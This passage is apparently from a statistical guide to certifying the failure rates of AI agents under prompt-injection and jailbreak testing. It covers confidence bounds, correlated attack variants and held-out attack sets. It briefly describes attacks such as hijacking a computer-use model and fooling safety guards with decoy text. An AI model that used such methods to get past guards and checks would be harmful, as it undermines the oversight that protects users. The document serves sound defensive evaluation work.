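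The construction guarantees coverage of at least 1 − δ at every true failure rate. The bound falls below the true rate only when the probability of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer is under δ. The largest count that meets this condition, together with all lower counts, has a total probability under δ, so the bound is wrong with probability at most δ.

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use the Clopper-Pearson bound in *CORE-RL* to accept or reject control software that a buyer can query but not inspect. A trial is one complete run in a simulator, and it counts as a failure if the software misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. A configuration passes if the bound on its failure rate is no higher than the target. The researchers rejected the normal approximation because it is least reliable when the failure rate is near zero. They restart the simulator from a fresh random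 state for each run because the guarantee holds only for independent trials.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to repeated responses to one fixed prompt, so its bounds describe only that prompt. One example had no harmful responses at a lower randomness setting and four at a higher one. The paper lists as a shortcoming that the bounds jump whenever a harmful response appears. For the email agent, the bound is 0.30% after 1,000 clean trials, and a failure on the next trial raises it to 0.47%. This seems a fair response to the evidence, though it tempts an evaluator to stop just before the next failure. The guarantee assumes a fixed number of trials, and bounds that remain valid under early stopping need a different construction.

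### The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals

Two other methods lie between the normal approximation and Clopper-Pearson. The Wilson interval, from 1927, keeps the bell curve but corrects its width. The normal formula calculates the spread from the observed rate, which is why the spread vanishes after a clean run. Wilson's method calculates it from the candidate rate instead, and the upper bound is the larger p that solves

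(p − k/n)² = 1.645² × p(1 − p)/n.

For a clean run, the solution is 2.71/(n + 2.71), or 0.27% after 1,000 trials.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. For k failures in n trials, its upper bound is the 95% quantile of Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½), which is equivalent to starting the count with half a failure and half a success. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the bound is 0.19%.

| Method | Bound, 0 failures in 1,000 | Bound, 3 failures in 1,000 | Clean trials needed for a 1% claim | Chance that an agent at 1% gets through them |
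|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% | 0.58% | 1 | 99% |
| Jeffreys | 0.19% | 0.70% | 191 | 15% |
| Wilson | 0.27% | 0.75% | 268 | 6.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.30% | 0.77% | 299 | 5.0% |

The lower bounds look attractive, but the last column gives their price. Coverage at 1,000 trials also varies with the true failure rate:

| True failure rate | Normal | Jeffreys | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
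| 0.1% | 63% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2% | 86% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3% | 80% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1% | 93% | 93% | 97% | 97% |

At a true rate of 0.1%, the Clopper-Pearson bound is always above the true rate, because even a clean run gives a bound of 0.30%. The bound is therefore conservative, with more coverage than the company asked for. The Jeffreys bound has too little coverage when the true rate is just above 0.19%. Every clean run then gives a bound slightly below the true rate, and coverage is about 85%. Wilson's coverage at these low rates is worst just above 0.27%, where it is about 93%.

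Brown and colleagues traced the dip in the Jeffreys interval's coverage to its upper limit after zero failures, and substituted the Clopper-Pearson limit in that case only. This removes the Jeffreys method's advantage for runs with no failures, which safety claims most often rely on. The coverage of a one-sided version still drops to about 90% for true failure rates just above 0.39%.

### Whether to accept the conservative bound

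Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for small samples. They argue that most statistical models are approximations, so a 95% interval should cover the true rate about 95% of the time but need not reach that figure at every possible rate. Corcoran and Mehta objected, in a comment published with the article, that too much coverage is not as bad as too little, and Casella, another commenter, thought that anyone who promises 95% coverage should deliver it.

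Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, calculates how much wider the intervals must be, and how many more trials are needed, to guarantee coverage. With a 1% target and no failures, the exact bound needs 31 more trials than Wilson and 108 more than Jeffreys. At ten cents a trial, that adds about $3 or $11. Expert campaigns cost far more, so the saving from using Wilson or Jeffreys would matter there, but it comes from letting more bad agents through.

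Casella, Corcoran and Mehta preferred other exact intervals that are shorter than Clopper-Pearson and still guarantee coverage. Agresti and Min (2001) explain in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* that inverting one two-sided test, instead of two separate one-sided tests, gives less conservative intervals. That option doesn't exist for a claim that has only an upper bound. Suppose someone lowers the Clopper-Pearson bound for three failures from 0.77% to 0.70%, and keeps the bounds for fewer failures no higher than that. If an agent's true rate is 0.75%, every result with three or fewer failures would then give a bound below the true rate, and the probability of such a result is above 5%. So any sensible upper bound that is lower than Clopper-Pearson for some number of failures breaks the coverage guarantee for some true rates.

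Clopper-Pearson is therefore the right choice for a safety certificate, because misleading the people who rely on the certificate with a bound that is too low is worse than making the company run extra trials because the bound is too high. Wilson is a reasonable choice for error bars on a chart, where an error in either direction is equally bad.

### One-sided and two-sided bounds

A claim that the failure rate is below 1% is wrong only if the true rate is 1% or higher, so the company can assign the whole permitted error of 5% to the upper bound. A two-sided 95% interval assigns 2.5% to each end, which makes its upper end a one-sided bound at 97.5% confidence. For three failures in 1,000 trials, the one-sided 95% bound is 0.77%, while the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.06% to 0.87%.

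Confusing one-sided bounds with two-sided intervals usually makes a claim weaker than it needs to be. For Claude 2's four cases in 328 prompts, the exact two-sided 95% interval had an upper end of 3.09%, but the one-sided 95% bound is 2.8%. Nazeri and colleagues split the allowed error between the two limits even after a clean run, when the lower limit is zero and can't be wrong. This raises the number of clean trials needed for a 1% claim at 95% confidence from 299 to 368. Bowyer and colleagues' published code also returns two-sided intervals. A company that wants a one-sided 95% bound from such software has to request a 90% interval and take the upper end.

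The recommendations for two-sided intervals don't automatically apply to an upper bound either. The sampling distribution of a low failure rate is skewed, which can make good one-sided intervals harder to construct, as *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* (2009) points out. In a two-sided interval, an upper end that is wrong too often can be offset by a lower end that is wrong too rarely, but a one-sided upper bound has no lower end to offset its errors. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the two-sided methods they compare benefit from this cancellation.

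### The Bayesian reading

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the distribution after k failures in n trials is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The 95% quantile of this updated distribution is an upper credible bound, meaning that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying below it, given the prior. Most people mistakenly interpret a confidence bound this way.

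The simplest prior, the uniform prior, treats all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its upper bound equals the Clopper-Pearson bound with one extra clean trial, so the two are nearly identical unless the test is very small. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and near 1. Before any test, it gives a 6.4% chance that the rate is below 1%, compared with 1% under the uniform prior, so its bound after a clean run is much lower.

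Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior, which performed very well in their simulation. However, they drew the true rates from that same uniform distribution, which guarantees correct average coverage. When they repeated the simulation with rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, though this problem lessened as the sample size grew.

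A stronger prior can replace trials. Suppose the old version of the email agent had 299 clean trials. If the company starts from a uniform prior and counts those trials in full as evidence about the new version, its prior for the new version is Beta(1, 300), whose 95% quantile is 0.99%. The company could then claim an upper bound of 1% before anyone had attacked the new version. Some of the old evidence probably carries over, but how much is a judgement. A company that reports a Bayesian bound should therefore publish its prior with k and n, so that readers who disagree with the prior can calculate their own bound.

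### How much a clean run tells us

An upper bound separates the failure rates that a test can rule out from those it can't, but it doesn't compare the rates that remain. The likelihood ratio compares two rates by dividing the probability of the test result under one by its probability under the other. Multiplying the prior odds between the two rates by this ratio gives the odds after the test.

Kaur calculates that a run of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, is 0.77 times as likely to produce no failures if the failure rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%. This ratio is (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, and a ratio of 1 would provide no evidence for either rate. If the two rates seemed equally likely beforehand, a run with no failures lowers the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44%. A company could not use this run to show that it had halved a failure rate of 0.1%.

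The same run is much stronger evidence about higher rates. For a rate of 1% against 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, which lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. For 1% against 0.1%, it is 0.009. The strength of the evidence from 520 prompts without a failure therefore depends on which two rates someone wants to tell apart.

A single failure can favour either the higher or the lower failure rate, depending on which rates are compared. When 0.1% is compared with 0.05%, one failure in 520 prompts favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.54, which is stronger evidence than the clean run gives for the lower one. When 1% is compared with 0.5%, one failure favours the lower rate by almost seven to one, because an agent with a 1% failure rate would be expected to fail about five times. Kaur finds that one failure in 520 favours neither rate when the higher rate is about 0.27% and the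 lower rate is half that.

### What 95% does not say about the tested agent

GS and colleagues write their guarantee as a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true failure rate is at or below the upper bound. This confidence level describes how reliably the method produces a correct bound, not how likely it is that the tested agent's true rate falls below the bound computed for it. Calculating that second probability requires a prior.

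The difference matters most for published results. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% fails at least once in about 95% of 299-trial tests, and those tests give a correct bound. In the other 5%, it has no failures and gets a bound just under 1%, which is wrong. The coverage is 95%, but the company would announce a 1% claim only after a test with no failures, so every claim it announced about this agent would be false.

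## Trials that are not independent

The bounds so far assume that trials are independent, so knowing the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of another. In the company's log of 40 seeds, 12 of the 2,000 responses were failures. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 0.97%, just low enough to claim a failure rate below 1%. But all 12 failures came from a single seed. If the team had written a different email in its place, there might well have been no failures, and with two such seeds there might have been 24. Because the result depends so much on one email, it can't be as precise as a result from 2,000 independent trials.

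### Where the correlation comes from

Repeated samples of one prompt are the clearest case of dependent trials, since only the model's random choice of words differs between them. Paraphrases of one seed share a pretext, and emails built from one template share a layout that the agent may have learned to treat as suspicious. A human red-teamer tends to reuse certain tricks, and so does a model that writes attacks, so hundreds of emails from one source may test only a few weaknesses. Attacks can also share a target, such as the same mailbox or the same user task.

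Trials that share a feature can be independent, depending on what the claim covers. The company's program picks one of eight attack methods at random for every email, so 200 emails include about 25 of each method. These trials are independent because each email is a fresh draw and the claim covers only that mix of eight methods. Trials are correlated when the company draws one seed and makes thirty variants of it.

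The problem also appears when a claim extends beyond the source of the attacks. If one attacker model wrote every email and the company makes a claim about attackers in general, the company has sampled only one attacker, however many emails that model wrote. Likewise, the sample size for a claim about new attack methods is the number of methods tested.

### How much a correlated trial is worth

Statisticians call a group of related trials a cluster. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the proportion of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters:

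ρ = between-cluster variance / (between-cluster variance + within-cluster variance).

ρ is 0 if trials from the same seed are no more alike than trials from different seeds, and 1 if trials from the same seed always agree. If one trial fails, another trial from the same seed fails with probability p + ρ(1 − p), which is close to ρ when p is small. In the company's log, 11 of the other 49 responses from the vulnerable seed also failed (22%), so ρ is about 0.22.

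The design effect is the factor by which correlation multiplies the variance of the observed failure rate. For clusters of m trials each, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

a formula that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would estimate the rate equally well. With 50 responses per seed and ρ = 0.22, the design effect is 11.8, so the 2,000 responses are worth about 170.

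Even a small ρ matters when clusters are large. In Kaur's example, ρ = 0.1 with 25 prompts per cluster gives a design effect of 3.4, which makes the effective sample about 70% smaller than the nominal one. As m grows, the effective number of trials from one cluster approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.1, a million samples of one prompt estimate the average rate no better than ten independent prompts would. The same limit applies when a model judge rates one answer repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten such ratings were worth fewer than two independent ones.

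When clusters differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty* suggests using the average size for m as a reasonable approximation. This can be badly wrong for attacks, because red teams tend to make many more variants of the attacks that look promising. Suppose 99 seed attacks have 20 variants each and one has 1,020. The average is still 30, which gives a design effect of 3.9 at ρ = 0.1. The correct calculation weights each cluster by its size and gives 36.9.

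Results on related questions in real test sets can be very highly correlated. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 5,200 questions generated from a set of rules, with an average of 45 questions per rule. A model that could handle a rule usually answered most of that rule's questions correctly, so the extra variants added little information. Across 30 models, the correlation within a rule (ρ) was between 0.87 and 0.91, which reduced the effective sample size to about 130. For a model with 75% accuracy, this increased the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

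### A hundred seeds with thirty variants each

Suppose the company wants to claim a failure rate below 0.1%. It writes 100 seeds, has a program make 30 variants of each, and sees no failures in 3,000 trials. If the trials were independent, an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 3,000 with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 5.0%, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be just under 0.1%.

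The beta-binomial model allows for seeds that differ. Each seed has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p, and the variants of that seed then succeed or not independently at that rate. The two parameters of the distribution follow from p and ρ:

α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1).

The probability that all m variants of a seed are unsuccessful is the product

[β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + m − 1)/(α + β + m − 1)].

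For p = 0.1% and ρ = 0.1, α is 0.009 and β is 8.991. In this distribution, about 2% of seeds have a success rate above 1%, but they account for more than 90% of all successes. The chance that all 30 variants of a seed fail is 98.65%, compared with 97.04% under independence. Over 100 seeds, the chance of a clean run is therefore 26%, about five times what the company assumed.

One shortcut is to put the effective sample size into the exact binomial formula. For this test, the design effect is 3.9 and the effective sample size is 769, so the shortcut gives a 46% chance of a run with no failures. The table compares the two methods.

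| ρ | Clean run at a true rate of 0.1%, beta-binomial | Upper bound at 95%, beta-binomial | Clean run at a true rate of 0.1%, shortcut | Upper bound at 95%, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 0.10% | 5.0% | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 7.2% | 0.11% | 9.8% | 0.13% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 0.22% | 46% | 0.39% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.75% | 82% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 3.0% | 90% | 3.0% |

The shortcut is wrong because the design effect describes the variance of the observed rate, while a certificate after a clean run depends on the probability of seeing no failures. Two sets of seeds can have the same failure rate and the same ρ but very different chances of a clean run. Suppose the failure rate is 0.1% and ρ = 0.1. If about 1% of seeds succeed 10% of the time and the rest never do, the chance of a clean run is 38%. If one seed in 10,000 always succeeds and the others succeed 0.09% of the time, it is 7%. These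 are the highest and lowest chances possible for those values, so no set of seeds could produce the shortcut's 46%.

The beta-binomial bound also depends on the beta distribution being roughly right. With ρ still at 0.1, the least favourable pattern raises the bound from 0.22% to 0.32%.

For a clean run with a low failure rate and the correct ρ, the shortcut is conservative. It therefore requires more trials than necessary: certifying 0.1% at ρ = 0.1 takes 390 clean seeds by the shortcut and 221 by the beta-binomial. The shortcut is also awkward to apply once there are failures, because it converts the log's 12 failures in 2,000 trials into 1.02 failures in 170. Kaur recommends computing the exact bound on the actual counts and reporting a separate bound from a model that includes the correlation. Readers are likely to remember the smaller number, so the claim should use the bound that includes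 the correlation.

### A clean run cannot reveal ρ

A clean run can't be used to estimate ρ, because ρ depends on whether failures cluster in the same seeds and a clean run has no failures. Both variances in the definition are zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. A clean run can't rule out the worst case either, because at any given failure rate, a higher ρ makes a clean run more likely. The company's 3,000 clean trials are compatible with every row of the table, so its upper bound could be anything from 0.10% to 3.0%, depending on ρ.

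The company therefore has to estimate ρ from other data, preferably before the test. The most natural source is a log where some attacks succeeded, perhaps from an older version of the agent or from the current version with its filters turned off. Such an estimate may not apply to the agent being tested, because fixing the agent changes which seeds work. It can also be very noisy. The estimate of 0.22 from the company's earlier log depends entirely on one vulnerable seed, so a cautious plan would assume a much higher value.

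Another approach is to compare the attacks themselves instead of their outcomes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) breaks each jailbreak, an attack meant to get past a model's safety training, into its component techniques. It ignores the techniques that all the attacks share and scores each pair of attacks by the fraction of the remaining techniques they have in common. It uses these scores as correlations to calculate an effective sample size. Ten equally weighted attacks in which every pair scores 0.5 would count as 1.8 attacks. The scores don't depend on any attack succeeding, so an evaluator could compute them even if every attack failed. But similar composition is only a proxy for similar outcomes, and a small change in wording may decide whether an attack works.

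If none of this is convincing, the company can assume that variants of a seed always agree. The upper bound is then the same as for 100 clean trials, 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. This bound holds for any value of ρ, because a seed with 30 variants is at least as likely to produce a failure as a single email. The only remaining assumption is that the 100 seeds are independent draws, which is doubtful if four people wrote 25 seeds each and the claim is about red-teamers in general.

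### What attempt curves show about correlation

Many developers now publish an attack success rate at N, the share of targets that an attacker breaks at least once in N attempts. If attempts are independent and all have the same success rate p, this share is again 1 − (1 − p)^N. The further the published figures fall below this value, the more the success rate varies between targets.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a test in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface while an automated attacker called Shade tried to hijack it. With extended thinking and no added safeguards, the attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and against 78.6% of its goals with 200. If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would reach about 79%, and 200 would achieve practically every goal.

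Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses a benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked against several models. It reports results for one attempt and for 15 attempts, without added safeguards for the Claude models.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | almost 100% |
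| Opus 5, injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 | 7.2% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, injection benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 | 38% |

The gap for Opus 5 is small but not a rounding error. Even if its single-attempt rate was really 0.15%, independence predicts 2.2%. (Anthropic has since described a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on this benchmark.)

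For Opus 4.6, the attack success rate at 200 attempts was far below the prediction, even though the attacker could refine the attack between attempts. Learning from earlier attempts should have pushed the rate above the prediction.

When success rates vary between goals, repeated attempts achieve fewer goals than independence predicts. Suppose an attacker has 100 goals, and each attempt succeeds half the time on one goal and never on the other 99. The average success rate is 0.5%, so if attempts were independent with that rate, 1,000 attempts at each goal would achieve about 99% of the goals. The attacker would actually achieve only one, probably within a few attempts.

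Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this explanation on data from repeated attacks with 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance of success rose with the number of attempts as the independence formula predicts. The average over prompts rose much more slowly because some prompts had tiny success rates per attempt. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was an exception that supports the explanation. Attackers broke it on every prompt within their budget, so it had no group of very resistant prompts, and its average rose much faster than those of the other models.

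Differences between targets can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini. The one that makes simple random changes to the text had the lower success rate with a single attempt but overtook the other by the 15th. The researchers use a beta-binomial model to describe how the success rate changes with the number of attempts and to extrapolate to larger numbers.

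Fitting the same beta-binomial model to the two figures for Opus 4.6 gives a ρ of about 0.38. The two figures for Opus 5 give about 0.08, though rounding allows anything from roughly 0.01 to 0.15. These are only rough estimates, because two figures are too few to test a model with two parameters and the Opus 4.6 attacker was learning. They do suggest that ρ = 0.1 in the 100-seed example was not especially pessimistic.

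The Opus 5 card also has two tests with nearly the same success rate per attempt but different clustering. In the graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in a single scenario out of 14. In coding, 0.56% of 8,000 attempts succeeded, spread over 13 of 40 scenarios. If attempts were independent, we would expect successes in about nine scenarios in the first test and 27 in the second.

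Shade's 200 attempts on each scenario form a single campaign, so the sample size is 14, with one failure. If the scenarios were random draws, the upper bound on the share of scenarios that this attacker can break in 200 attempts would be about 30%. An evaluator who treated all 2,800 attempts as independent would get an upper bound of 0.82% and could claim a failure rate below 1%.

For a customer, correlation within targets is partly good news, since an attacker who keeps repeating a failed idea gains little. For the company's test it is bad news for exactly the same reason: repeating a failed idea tells the company little about the ideas it has not tried.

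### More seeds or more variants

The most reliable remedy is to use the budget for new seeds. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a simple case in which the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Answering each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and answering it six times cuts it by five ninths, but no amount of resampling can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions halves the variance, and adding more questions keeps reducing it toward zero.

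But new seeds can be expensive. Suppose an expert charges $20 to write a seed, while making, running and scoring one variant costs $0.10. The table shows how many clean seeds it takes to certify a failure rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence under the beta-binomial model.

| Variants per seed | Seeds if ρ = 0.1 | Total trials | Cost | Seeds if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 2,995 | $60,200 | 2,995 |
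| 10 | 429 | 4,290 | $9,000 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 221 | 6,630 | $5,100 | 750 |
| 100 | 131 | 13,100 | $3,900 | 578 |

Variants save a lot of money if ρ is 0.1. If ρ is 0.5, a company that stops at 221 seeds with 30 variants each has less than a third of the seeds it needs, and it can't detect the mistake from its clean run. Only the first row is the same for both values. There is no reason to make variants when a program can write a new seed for almost nothing, as in the company's scheme of eight methods and fifty goals.

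### One outcome per seed

A company that already has clustered results can reduce each seed to one outcome in either of two ways. It can pick one variant of each seed at random, before looking at the results. This gives independent trials of the original failure rate per email but discards most of the data. Or it can count a seed as a failure if any of its variants succeeded. This uses all the data but measures a stricter rate, the share of attack ideas that work at least once in 30 versions. An upper bound on this rate is also an upper bound on the rate per email.

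For the log of 40 seeds, the second method gives one failure in 40 and an upper bound of 11%, compared with 0.97% if the company treated its 2,000 responses as independent. The 11% bound may be far too high for the rate per email, but the method doesn't require an estimate of ρ.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied a related problem, how narrow training can make a model broadly harmful. Nadaf sampled 50 answers to each of eight main questions, but treated each prompt, not each answer, as one unit in the statistical tests.

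### Cluster-robust errors and hierarchical models

Cluster-robust standard errors keep all the data and correct the margin of error instead. Social scientists developed them, and Miller brought them to language-model evaluation. For each cluster, the method adds up the trials' deviations from the overall average score and squares the total. It then sums these squares, takes the square root, and divides by the number of trials. When trials in a cluster deviate in the same direction, their deviations add up instead of canceling, which increases the standard error.

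In Miller's tests with Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. It was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each translated into several languages. The Python library *evalci* (2026) includes clustered standard errors among its built-in methods, so applying them takes little extra work.

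For the company's log, the standard error is 0.17 percentage points without clustering and 0.59 with it. Clustering raises the upper bound from the normal approximation from 0.88% to 1.6%, which no longer supports the claim of a rate below 1%. Even 1.6% is too optimistic to trust, because the normal approximation is unreliable when failures are rare. If one seed in 40 is vulnerable, 36% of tests with 40 seeds will include no vulnerable seed, and both the clustered error and the upper bound will be zero. Cluster-robust errors are useful for evaluations with many clusters and plenty of failures, but not for certifying a low failure rate from a run with no failures.

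A hierarchical model describes each level of variation, and the beta-binomial is the simplest example. Larger models can add separate effects for the red-teamer, the seed and the variant. Feng and colleagues choose the α and β that make the observed number of successes on every target most probable, which also gives an estimate of ρ, equal to 1/(α + β + 1). In a simulation with 159 targets, 50 attempts per target gave almost as precise a fit as 1,000. Beyond 50 attempts, precision improves mainly with the number of targets, which is another reason to prefer new seeds.

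The assumptions these models require are a bigger drawback than their computing time. An evaluator has to choose the shape of each distribution, and a small number of failures provides little evidence for checking that choice. After a run with no failures, a Bayesian version still gives an upper bound, but that bound depends largely on the prior for ρ. The company should therefore show how the bound changes when ρ is higher.

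## Building disjoint held-out attack sets

Independent trials are still poor evidence if the company used the same attacks to improve its agent. Suppose the team runs 299 attacks, finds that four succeed, then fixes the agent and reruns the attacks until none succeed. The agent could still fail often on other emails, so the 1% bound that 299 clean trials normally give doesn't apply.

Choosing among finished versions is a milder case of the same problem. Suppose the team has 20 versions that each fail 1% of the time, and tests each on its own 299 fresh attacks. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%, and the team will want to release that one. Attacks used to train, tune or choose the agent can show where it is weak, but a certificate needs a held-out set that nobody who builds or tunes the agent sees before the final test.

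In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors, small classifiers that screen what an agent reads for injections, and set each to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless inputs. One detector, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a public benchmark, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, which simulates an agent's tools. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA inputs. They had followed the usual rules, since BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu found nothing from the test half in PIGuard's training data. But the same generator produced both halves, and both place attacks in the same kinds of emails, tables and code. When Liu also counted attacks from the training half, PIGuard's score was 97.9%, so the official split had removed less than three points of its advantage. The AgentDojo injections were detectable,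 since another detector caught 82.2% of them, and Liu found no benchmark attacks in that detector's training data.

### Splitting by group

Suppose the company has a pool of 6,000 attack emails from its red team, public collections and customers' reports. It first labels each email with its seed and its family, the attack method it uses, such as role-play or encoding. Then it assigns whole groups to either development or the final test. A random split by email would put one wording of a seed in the training data and another in the test, so the agent would face attacks it had practically seen before.

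Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, trained classifiers to recognise harmful chatbot responses. They put each question to as many as 16 models with several attack techniques, which turned 9,968 prompts into 563,216 prompt-response pairs. A random split would have put nearly every question on both sides, and a classifier could have scored well by memorising questions, so they kept all pairs with the same question on the same side. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, likewise keeps every paraphrase or disguised version of a seed on the same side as the original.

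Labels identify related attacks only when somebody has recorded the relationship, and much of the content in public collections is copied from other collections. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, combined 868,374 attack records from existing datasets and found that 49% were exact duplicates. Among the remaining 444,498 attacks, the survey identified 63,529 reusable templates, which means many attacks that aren't identical still share most of their text.

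A search for copied text also misses paraphrases. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026), which proposes a defence against injections, describes an audit that compared held-out prompts with training prompts, checking for shared runs of 13 tokens (words or parts of words) and for similar meaning. AdvBench had few shared runs, but about 15% of its prompts had a close paraphrase. If 15% of the company's 299 test emails paraphrase attacks that the agent has learned to resist, only about 254 trials test anything new, and the upper bound on the failure rate for new attacks is 1.2% instead of 1.0%. If half of them do, it is 2%.

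*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) directly measures the effect in six datasets for classifiers that recognise malware from pictures of its code. Removing near-duplicates lowered accuracy by 5.3 to 10.5 points in the four datasets with substantial leakage between training and test data, and did not measurably lower it in the other two. It also changed the makeup of the test data. In one dataset, the largest class grew from 13% to 29% of the test images, and in another, some malware families disappeared from the test. When the email company finds a near-duplicate, it should therefore delete the development copy and leave the test set as drawn, so that the test still follows the attack distribution in the claim.

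### Freezing everything and running once

Before anyone opens the held-out set, the company fixes everything that could change the count: the version of the agent, its filters and their thresholds, the number of trials, the number of failures allowed, and the judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. The company needs a separate calibration set to choose the thresholds. Liu set each detector's threshold on the same harmless inputs used for the reported scores, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors because a real deployment has to choose its threshold in advance. Even the simplest plan therefore has three disjoint sets of attacks, for training, calibration and the final test.

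*PIDS-Bench* comes with a checksum for each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits a single character. Checksums would also work for secret attacks. The company could publish them before the test, and an auditor could confirm afterwards that nobody had swapped out the difficult emails.

The company then runs the test once. Jeon and colleagues used their 42,899 held-out examples only after choosing between models on other data. A team that looks at the failures, changes the agent and tests it on the same attacks again is using its held-out set as a development set.

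### What each kind of split supports

The company can hold out prompts, seeds, whole attack families or all attacks by certain authors. Each step down this table allows a broader claim but leaves fewer units to count.

| Held out | What the test can still share with development | What the claim can cover | Unit for the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Seeds, methods and authors | New wordings of known attacks | Prompt |
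| Seeds | Methods and authors | New attack ideas that use known methods | Seed |
| Families | Authors and their habits | Methods that development did not use | Family |
| Authors | Whatever all attackers know | Attacks by other people | Author |

A large set of prompts can contain little variation. The public prompts for SAA, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, all share one request and differ mainly in the added string. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of jailbreak detectors, therefore uses a new set with 850 different requests, which provides 850 seeds but still only one family.

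*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) gives an example where holding out only prompts, rather than whole attack families, would have been badly misleading. The attacks target guards, which are models that check text for harm before an application acts on it. The attacker follows a harmful request with an imitation of the guard's own question and a harmless decoy text, and the guard often judges the decoy instead. A simple defence flags text containing label-like strings from a fixed English list. It stopped every attack from the families used in development, so a test on new prompts from those families would have shown a failure rate of zero. But it missed 23% of attacks from held-out families, and all of the misses came from two families with labels in Spanish or Chinese.

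Holding out authors rather than families can make another large difference. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers of malicious prompts on 18 datasets and measured their AUC, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests on unseen prompts from the same datasets, gave results 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than leaving out a whole dataset. Different people usually compile different datasets, so leaving one out is close to holding out authors. A classifier could also identify a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, and a detector can learn these differences between datasets instead of learning to recognise attacks.

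A narrower held-out set can be enough for a narrower claim. If the company claims only that fewer than 1% of emails from its eight known methods succeed, it can hold out seeds and use all eight methods in development, as long as it names those methods in the claim.

### How many held-out families a claim needs

One held-out set is enough for the final test of a claim about known attack methods. Splitting 3,000 trials into ten sets of 300 adds no evidence. A claim about new methods needs many sets, because each attack family then counts as one trial.

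Suppose the company holds out 20 families and draws 150 emails from each, and none of the 3,000 succeeds. Say that a family gets through if at least one of its 150 emails works, and let q be the share of all families that would get through. If the held-out families are independent draws from all families, the zero-failure formula applies with families in place of emails, and the upper bound after J clean families is:

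q = 1 − δ^(1/J).

| Clean families | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 53% | 68% |
| 10 | 21% | 26% | 37% |
| 20 | 11% | 14% | 21% |
| 59 | 3.8% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 299 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

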